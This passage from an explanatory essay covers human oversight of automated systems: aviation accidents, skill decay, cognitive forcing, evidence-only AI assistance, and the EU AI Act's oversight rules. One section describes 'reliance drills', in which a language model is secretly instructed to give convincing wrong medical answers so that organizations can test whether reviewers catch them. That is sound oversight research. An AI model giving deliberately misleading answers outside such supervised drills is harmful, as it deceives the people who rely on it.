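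Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should stop itself. If the operator has several minutes, a manual response may work. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process. An aircraft is harder to protect because nobody can switch it off in flight. Crews can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, but practising them requires realistic simulators and a good knowledge of what can fail. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most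 operator training.

The paper argues from a handful of earlier studies and doesn't estimate how often takeovers fail. A more recent reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects that specialists in the field tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variation is an asset, and that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without it. People sometimes improvise well in situations that no procedure covers, as the first of the following flights shows.

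### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. According to the Australian investigators' final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began intermittently sending wrong values to other systems. These included the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerous value.

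The computers were supposed to handle a faulty unit:

- They compared the three units' values for the angle of attack, and normally used the average of the first two.
- If one of those two differed greatly from the others, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
- This worked for most false values, but not for several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart.

The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the unit failed, and the captain took control. Over the next two minutes the crew received a stream of messages, along with false warnings that the aircraft was close to a stall and that it was flying too fast. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady.

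Then the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. His controls then worked normally, but the aircraft had lost 690 feet by the time he began to climb back. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely, and again did not respond to the captain's stick for at least two seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

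At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The first pitch-down threw most people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The crew could not have prevented this, because the computers overrode the captain until the command ended, but the crew could reduce the harm afterwards. The second officer switched on the seat-belt sign and, 16 seconds after the nose first dropped, told everyone to sit down and fasten their belts, well before the second pitch-down.

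The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. It also considered a worse outcome from this design flaw very unlikely, so it would be too generous to credit the crew with saving all 315 people. The flight is better evidence that a crew can fly safely through a fault they have never seen and don't understand, as long as they still have reliable instruments. The flaw had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so no airline could have trained its pilots for it.

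The investigators could not establish what triggered the fault in the air data unit. One possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a circuit, which they described as a continuing risk for aircraft equipment. Seventeen years later, on 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. In an emergency directive issued in November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer as a possible contributing factor. Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. According to the directive, the autopilot stayed engaged throughout and the loss of altitude was brief, so the event provides little evidence about how pilots take over from automation.

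### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 another A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and all three speed readings became unreliable within seconds. The aircraft had three sets of sensors so that it could fly safely if one failed, but the same ice affected all of them, which is known as a common-cause failure. The table shows the sequence of events from BEA.

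| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. A stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
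| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

The initial fault was fairly harmless. The investigators simulated roughly the first 50 seconds and found that, without any input from the flying pilot, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The pilot's movements of the controls took it into the climb and then the stall. This is the most severe form of the override risk described earlier, because a person acted wrongly when doing almost nothing would have been safe for the moment.

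Several things made the pilots' task harder. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the flight-control computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The cockpit displayed no explicit message that the readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. For about ten seconds it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and BEA thinks its indications may have convinced the crew that their actions were right.

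The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The investigators suggest that the short warnings at the start may have seemed false, and that the pilots had rarely heard a stall warning in training. They also cite research showing that people under heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm, especially if it contradicts what they see.

The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The software treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and it could not give a stall warning without a valid angle. The aircraft was falling so steeply that the measured speeds dropped below this limit. When the flying pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. He may well have concluded that he had made things worse.

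The second pilot added some protection. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, and BEA considers his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term. The flying pilot lowered the nose for a while, then raised it again when the continuous warning began. Neither co-pilot identified the stall. They saw the same confusing displays and had similar gaps in their training, so they made the same mistake.

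### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation stayed on and acted on bad data. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, it added MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

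The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which the left sensor's readings were far too high. It relies on the preliminary accident reports.

| | Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with the right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
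| First automatic movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| What the crew did | Countered several movements, then cut electric power to the stabilizer and adjusted it by hand | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Cut the power, but apparently restored it about half a minute before impact |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 people killed | 157 people killed |

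The Ethiopian crew did diagnose the problem and find the right switches, but they didn't have the time and strength to finish the procedure. They cut power to the stabilizer while it was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. They seem to have turned the power back on to correct the stabilizer electrically, and five seconds after their last correction MCAS pushed the nose down again.

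Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, counter it immediately, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer without exceptional skill or strength. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators found that because of this classification, MCAS did not undergo a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed its problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

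ThePrint reports that pilots were assumed to recognize the failure within one second and react within three more. The crew who landed safely took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognize what was happening and stop MCAS, about 55 times as long. Even the smaller step of countering the movement with the switches took the crew of the accident flight up to eight seconds.

Boeing's simulator tests of pilots reproduced only the stabilizer's movement and its direct effects. A real sensor fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The faulty sensor therefore both triggered the dangerous movement and distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it, which is close to a common-cause failure.

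The Indonesian committee told victims' families that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The committee added that the manuals and training gave crews no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for them to respond properly. In its final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the committee also blamed the reliance on one sensor. The American investigators at the NTSB stressed the gap between the assumptions and what the crews faced, but said that their recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

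Boeing's reasoning shows how relying on a human backup can make an aircraft less safe while it is still being designed. Boeing counted on the pilots in its analysis, so the hazard looked less serious, which allowed weaker requirements for the machine. If the designers had assumed that many crews would need minutes to respond, they would have had a strong reason to make MCAS compare both sensors.

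### Counting the rescues

Accident reports are a biased sample of pilot takeovers. If crews handled 990 of 1,000 serious malfunctions and crashed in the other ten, someone who read only the accident reports would find that the crew had failed every time. Similarly, few people outside Lion Air would have heard of the crew who coped if the same aircraft had not crashed on its next flight.

Their success did not help the next crew, who met the same fault and had to diagnose it from the beginning. According to the NTSB, the first crew's captain told an engineer after landing about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but its account mentions no report of the automatic nose-down movements.

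The Air France 447 accident began with a loss of reliable airspeed, and the investigators at BEA examined 13 other such losses on A330s and the closely related A340s. In every case the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within safe limits. In most cases the altitude changed by no more than about 1,000 feet. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Air France 447.

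Despite these good outcomes, the crews had not done what the safety analysis expected. The investigators found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not correctly identified the problem. The crews mostly kept the nose where it was or descended a little, and later got the autopilot back. The simulation of the Air France flight suggests that the aircraft would have stayed fairly steady at first if nobody had touched the controls, so some of these crews may have succeeded mainly because they did little.

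Thirteen cases can't establish a low failure rate either. If one crew in five lost control after this fault, we would still see 13 safe outcomes in a row about 5% of the time. If the rate were one in 20, we would see them about half the time. The sample also leaves out events for which the investigators lacked data. One was a TAM flight in November 2003. Both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, much as the Air France pilot did. The nose reached 13° above the horizon, and the stall warning sounded several times. This crew responded to the warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

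Studying normal flights avoids some of this bias. In 2013 a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' representatives, set up with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. It concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks in everyday operations, including those from equipment malfunctions, but that they sometimes rely too much on automation and are reluctant to intervene. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA drew on the group's work in a 2019 report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, and gave an estimate that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. They argued that studying only accidents teaches the industry a lot about how people fail but very little about how they keep flights safe.

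The argument is sound, but the 20% figure doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevent. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would do no harm if the crew ignored them. Suppose crews manage a malfunction on two million of 10 million flights. Pilots prevented 200 accidents if one in 10,000 of those malfunctions would have destroyed the aircraft without a crew, but only two if the share was one in a million.

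To measure the crews' contribution, we would need to know what the aircraft would have done without them. Investigators can sometimes simulate this for a single flight. We would also need to subtract the accidents that crews cause when the machine is working or has only a minor fault. Routine observation is a poor guide to how crews will handle rare emergencies, since a crew can deal competently with a failed pump every month and still be unprepared for contradictory speed readings at 35,000 feet.

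### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to decay. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied the amount of automation, graded the pilots' performance, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

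The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised. They struggled more often and more seriously with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to have more trouble with these tasks.

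Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the link with mind-wandering doesn't prove causation. Still, the result changes what pilots should practice. An airline that has its pilots fly by hand occasionally may be maintaining the skill that fades least. Practice in recognizing a failed instrument without being told would be closer to what the crews of the three aircraft had to do.

The Air France pilots' poor handling may have had a different cause. BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, or practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. Part of their problem was probably that they had never acquired the skill, and more manual flying at low altitude would not have taught it. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and worried that later operators would not have those skills.

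In a much-discussed 2025 medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill over a far shorter time. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

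| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If three months with a detector really made them this much worse without it, that would be alarming for anyone who relies on people as a backup.

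There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or go without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. The total number of examinations rose by about three-quarters, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. The third row of the table is the hardest to explain by deskilling, because even with the software, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived. The software might have been of little help, but a change in patients or workload would explain both falls. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

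The study didn't measure where the doctors looked or how hard they searched. They may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software's signal, which would be closer to automation bias. If so, they may only need to know that the software is off, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need practice. A randomized trial with regular unaided sessions could distinguish between these explanations.

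### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers and some airlines want to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Today a long-haul crew often has three or four pilots, so two can always be in the cockpit while others rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would make the whole trip. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would rest while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations would have one pilot for the entire flight.

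The industry's case rests partly on cost and the difficulty of finding enough pilots, and partly on safety. The cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, and a pilot who has slept properly may be more alert for the landing. Airbus has also tested systems that can divert and land an aircraft if the pilots become incapacitated. Bainbridge says people can't sustain this kind of monitoring for more than half an hour, so supporters can reasonably ask how much safety a second pilot adds by watching an autopilot for hours.

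EASA published a study of both ideas in 2025. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken, a heavier workload in an emergency, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and unattended controls during toilet breaks. The study did not rule out that better cockpits could change this conclusion. Single-pilot flight would be even harder to justify, since there would be no colleague to wake.

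Qantas 72 and Air France 447 both ran into trouble during the cruise while one of their pilots was resting. The Air France captain came back 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, and by then the aircraft had already stalled. On the Qantas flight, the first pitch-down happened while the second officer was asking the cabin crew to send the first officer back. The first officer reached the cockpit more than five minutes later, after the second pitch-down. A resting pilot can help with the diversion and the landing but may not return in time to help in the first minute.

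Both aircraft also had a second pilot at the controls during that minute. On the Qantas flight, this let the captain concentrate on flying while someone else called for help and warned the passengers. On the Air France flight, the second pilot noticed the climb but did not prevent the accident. A second pilot is therefore probably at least as valuable for sharing the work as for catching mistakes.

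Remote pilots on the ground might fill part of the gap, but they would depend on a radio link and would know less about the state of the aircraft than a pilot who had just woken. If a storm or a software fault affected many aircraft at once, the remote pilots could face a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff faced.

Flight records alone are unlikely to settle the dispute. If flights with two pilots at the controls had one fatal accident in every five million, airlines would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a new arrangement is no worse. A regulator would have to decide long before then, using simulator tests and estimates of how quickly one pilot would recognize and handle a failure. Boeing relied on the same kinds of evidence for MCAS. Better tests would include all the false alarms that a real fault produces, and the pilots would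 not know what was coming.

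## Designs and legal rules meant to make human review effective

Airline pilots can rehearse emergencies in a simulator, but most people who review a machine's output learn on live cases and seldom find out what they missed. Seeing the machine's answer also makes them worse at catching its errors. Researchers have tested several ways to help, but most only partly offset this effect, and all of them take time, cost money or reduce accuracy elsewhere.

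### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's opinion along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

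The table shows accuracy on the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's opinion at once | 96% | 62% |
| Decided first | 94% | 66% |

The differences are small compared with their margins of error. If they are real, deciding first raises accuracy by four points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by two where the AI is right, so it improves total accuracy only if the AI errs on more than a third of the findings. This AI erred on about 6% of all findings, so a clinic that adopted the remedy would probably correct more of the AI's errors but make slightly more errors overall.

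The radiologists took no longer when they decided before seeing the AI's answer, which surprised the researchers. But they rarely changed their answers afterwards. They revised 70 of 10,560, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Recording a judgement first keeps the reviewer independent, but it may be better for someone else to settle disagreements with the AI.

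### Prompts that force people to think

Having people decide before they see a machine's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people who would otherwise accept the answer automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. In the three designs, people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

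On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately were right 8% of the time, and people in the forcing designs were right 27% of the time. Forcing recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. But over all questions, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%), so overall accuracy alone would not have shown this benefit.

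People who rated the system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff preferences may be a poor guide for a company choosing software. The forcing designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't.

The results have not carried over reliably to other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people checking an AI's plans and drafts missed errors least often when a prompt drew attention to the AI's assumptions, and most often when it asked "what if" questions. In medicine, training people to make themselves think has had mixed results. *Review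 of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

A delay also doesn't help a reviewer who has no way to check the answer. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice a bowl of rice in a photograph, but a bail judge given the same time still can't check whether a defendant will come back to court.

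### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A machine can also gather evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online workers judged whether sentences written by the company's chatbot were accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant pages, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

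The checker was least confident on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and it was right on only about 60% of these. Of these 280, unaided workers were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those that it got wrong. Workers who saw search results and quotations but no verdict were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. The second increase could easily be chance, but the evidence did not visibly reduce accuracy. Workers who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right on about 85% of the sentences where the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers where it was wrong.

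This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that candidate answers with reasons drew people toward a model's errors. It also suggests why access to the original records may have helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. A similar distinction mattered in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, where 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to send the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the biased AI flagged information without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

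The machine selects the evidence it quotes, so that evidence is not neutral. If the checker misses the only page that contradicts a sentence, a person who reads only its quotations will miss it too. Jain and colleagues also point out that the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so their results don't show how people would respond to misleading evidence.

Giving the least certain sentences to workers who were also shown evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided workers. Some of that gain may come from practice, since many of the workers shown evidence could have done the task before. In a later test of practised workers, evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them perform worse.

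Even the best arrangement left many errors unreviewed. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences it passed to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences where the AI's confidence was high, so no person saw them.

### Planted errors

Airports have long tested whether screeners notice rare dangers by adding a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system then reveals that the threat was fictional. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners in the United States whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

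In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which an organization secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice and records whether the people using it reject them. In their example, a language model receives hidden instructions to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question. Whoever runs the drill must be able to stop a planted error before it harms anyone, so the proposal would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency and would limit drills for nuclear command and control to a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills could make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice. The paper gives no trial results.

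Planting errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In the earlier model of how rare dangers affect a rational reviewer, suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The reviewer would catch about 21% of the dangerous cases. If the organization plants dangers in another 1% of cases, and the reviewer cares equally about finding those, the catch rate rises to about 50%. False alarms also rise, from fewer than one to about 13 per 10,000 harmless cases.

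Real people respond in roughly this way. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. An organization that stops planting errors should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors than it measured while planting them.

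### How many planted errors are enough

The catch rate is easy to estimate. If a reviewer catches k of n planted errors, the estimate is k/n. To get within a margin m of the true rate c with 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ 3.84 × c(1 − c) / m²

Estimating a catch rate of about 70% with a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 81 planted errors. A margin of five points requires 323. The table is based on a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, two of which contain a planted error.

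| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 10 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 50 |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 200 |

Twenty planted errors are hardly enough to tell a reviewer who misses half of them from one who misses one in six. About 100 is a reasonable minimum. Ten reviewers could together produce 100 results in a week, but those results would measure only the group's average, which could hide one person who catches almost nothing.

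Without planted errors, an expert would have to look for the reviewer's missed errors by rechecking cases the reviewer had passed. If the machine errs on one case in 1,000 and the reviewer catches half of those errors, the expert would have to recheck about 2,000 passed cases to find one missed error.

A reviewer's catch rate means little without their false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. An organization that has a person oversee a machine likewise needs to know what share of the wrong outputs, and of the correct ones, that person rejects.

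An agency that tests baggage screeners by projecting fake threats onto their X-ray images has to collect the results. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make sure airports submitted complete results from these tests, and that the agency analyse them nationally. The agency agreed.

### Why real errors may be harder to catch

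Planted errors can overstate how well a reviewer catches a machine's real errors. In the medical example by Hunter and colleagues, the model usually answers the question correctly unless someone tells it to mislead, so the drill puts a wrong answer on a case that is probably fairly easy. As Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty implies, a machine's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, where the reviewer is more likely to be wrong too.

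A planted error can also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that projected images sometimes contain visual flaws or show implausible scenes. A screener may learn to recognize those flaws instead of the threats.

People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a drill that uses planted errors can overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches. Suppose that 80% of a machine's real errors resemble the planted ones and 20% are new kinds, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. The reviewer's catch rate is then 90% in the drill but 78% on real errors. If conditions change and half of the real errors are new kinds, the rate on real errors falls to 60%, while the rate in the drill stays at 90%.

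Replaying real machine errors, including some from other organizations, would make the test more realistic. Testers could also plant a problem at the start of the process, because errors planted on the screens of reviewers such as the ZeroEyes analysts would test only the reviewers. For example, they could have an actor carry a fake gun past a school's cameras, after informing the police, to see whether the software raises an alert and whether a cancellation reaches the principal.

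### Practice without the machine

Unaided practice is meant to preserve the skills that pilots and other operators may lose when automation handles most of their work. The study by Jain and colleagues gives some indirect support. Unaided workers' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, a larger gain than any form of assistance had produced. The researchers didn't design the study to measure the effect of practice, though, and the average may have risen partly because the least able workers dropped out.

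The number of errors added by having people decide some cases alone depends on how accurate the machine is. In the running example, the machine errs on 5% of cases and the person on 10%. If the person decides one case in 20 alone, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.25%, or 25 extra errors in 10,000 cases. An organization can avoid most of these by checking the machine's answer afterwards. This is a second reason to have reviewers decide before seeing the machine's answer, since they practice unaided on every case and their decisions are still checked against the machine's.

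Practice for taking over from an automated system has to include recognizing that the system has failed. This usually requires a simulator, which is expensive, so crews will get much less practice than reviewers can get at a desk.

### What happens when nobody answers

Any system that asks a person for a decision needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Suppose that an AI agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. The user answers 80% of requests in time and refuses 60% of the harmful ones they answer. If unanswered requests go ahead, 4.8 of the ten harmful actions are prevented on average. If unanswered requests are blocked, the number rises to 6.8, although the user is no more attentive. Blocking them also stops an average of 1,998 harmless actions.

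That trade-off is worthwhile if the agent might delete a hospital's records, but not if it is sorting holiday photographs. A designer can vary the rule by action, letting the agent read files by default but not delete them.

This works only if doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. A strict default can also let an attacker easily halt the whole system by flooding reviewers with more requests than they can answer in time.

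### When the person and the machine disagree

The person's decision usually overrides the machine's, which makes sense if the person knows something the machine doesn't. Aviation has adopted the opposite rule for one kind of emergency, partly because of a collision.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals between aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations, with a warning system partly out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

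The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev continued to descend. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board the two planes died. German investigators found that international rules and manuals on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

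The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he didn't know that TCAS had told its crew to descend. Each of the two instructions to the Tupolev was reasonable, but both crews needed to follow the same source. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made the priority explicit. Pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of a TCAS instruction must not try to change the flight path until the conflict is over.

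TCAS is a good candidate for priority over the controller because it coordinates both aircraft, works with more recent information, and acts when there is no time for discussion. MCAS on the 737 MAX also repeatedly overrode pilots, but it depended on one sensor and no other system confirmed its commands. A machine should have priority only in situations where tests have shown that it is usually right when it disagrees with the person. Engineers also can't assume that everyone will follow a machine's instructions. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite.

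When there is more time, a third judge can settle disagreements between the person and the machine. In the running example, with an error correlation of 0.41, the two disagree on 8.6% of cases and are both wrong on 3.2%. A third judge who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly lowers the error rate to about 4.0%, compared with 5% for the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the third judge must be right on more than 79% of the disagreements, because that is how often the machine is right when the two disagree. This takes 860 extra judgements per 10,000 cases and doesn't correct the roughly 320 cases in which the person and the machine agree on the wrong answer.

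### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require many organizations to choose among these designs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. The safeguards must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate, they must enable the people in charge to:

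- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from a camera image. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their errors are uncorrelated, both will confirm only 1%. But two people who compare the same blurred photographs may well make the same mistake, and with an error correlation of 0.41, both would confirm about 4.7%. The law allows exceptions in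 law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have especially serious consequences.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. As the annotated text of *Article 14* shows, they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

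The article is weakest on automation bias. It requires providers to help people remain aware of the bias, but awareness alone doesn't seem to protect them. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and Jain and colleagues warned their workers in several places that the AI's ratings could be incorrect, yet both groups still followed wrong answers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also question how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because a deployer can create the bias without changing the software, for instance by giving each reviewer 400 cases a day.

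Chiodo and colleagues object that the article doesn't account for how much set-ups differ. A person who can only press a stop button and a person who works through a case with the machine can both count as human oversight, although they can correct very different errors.

### Whether such rules do more harm than good

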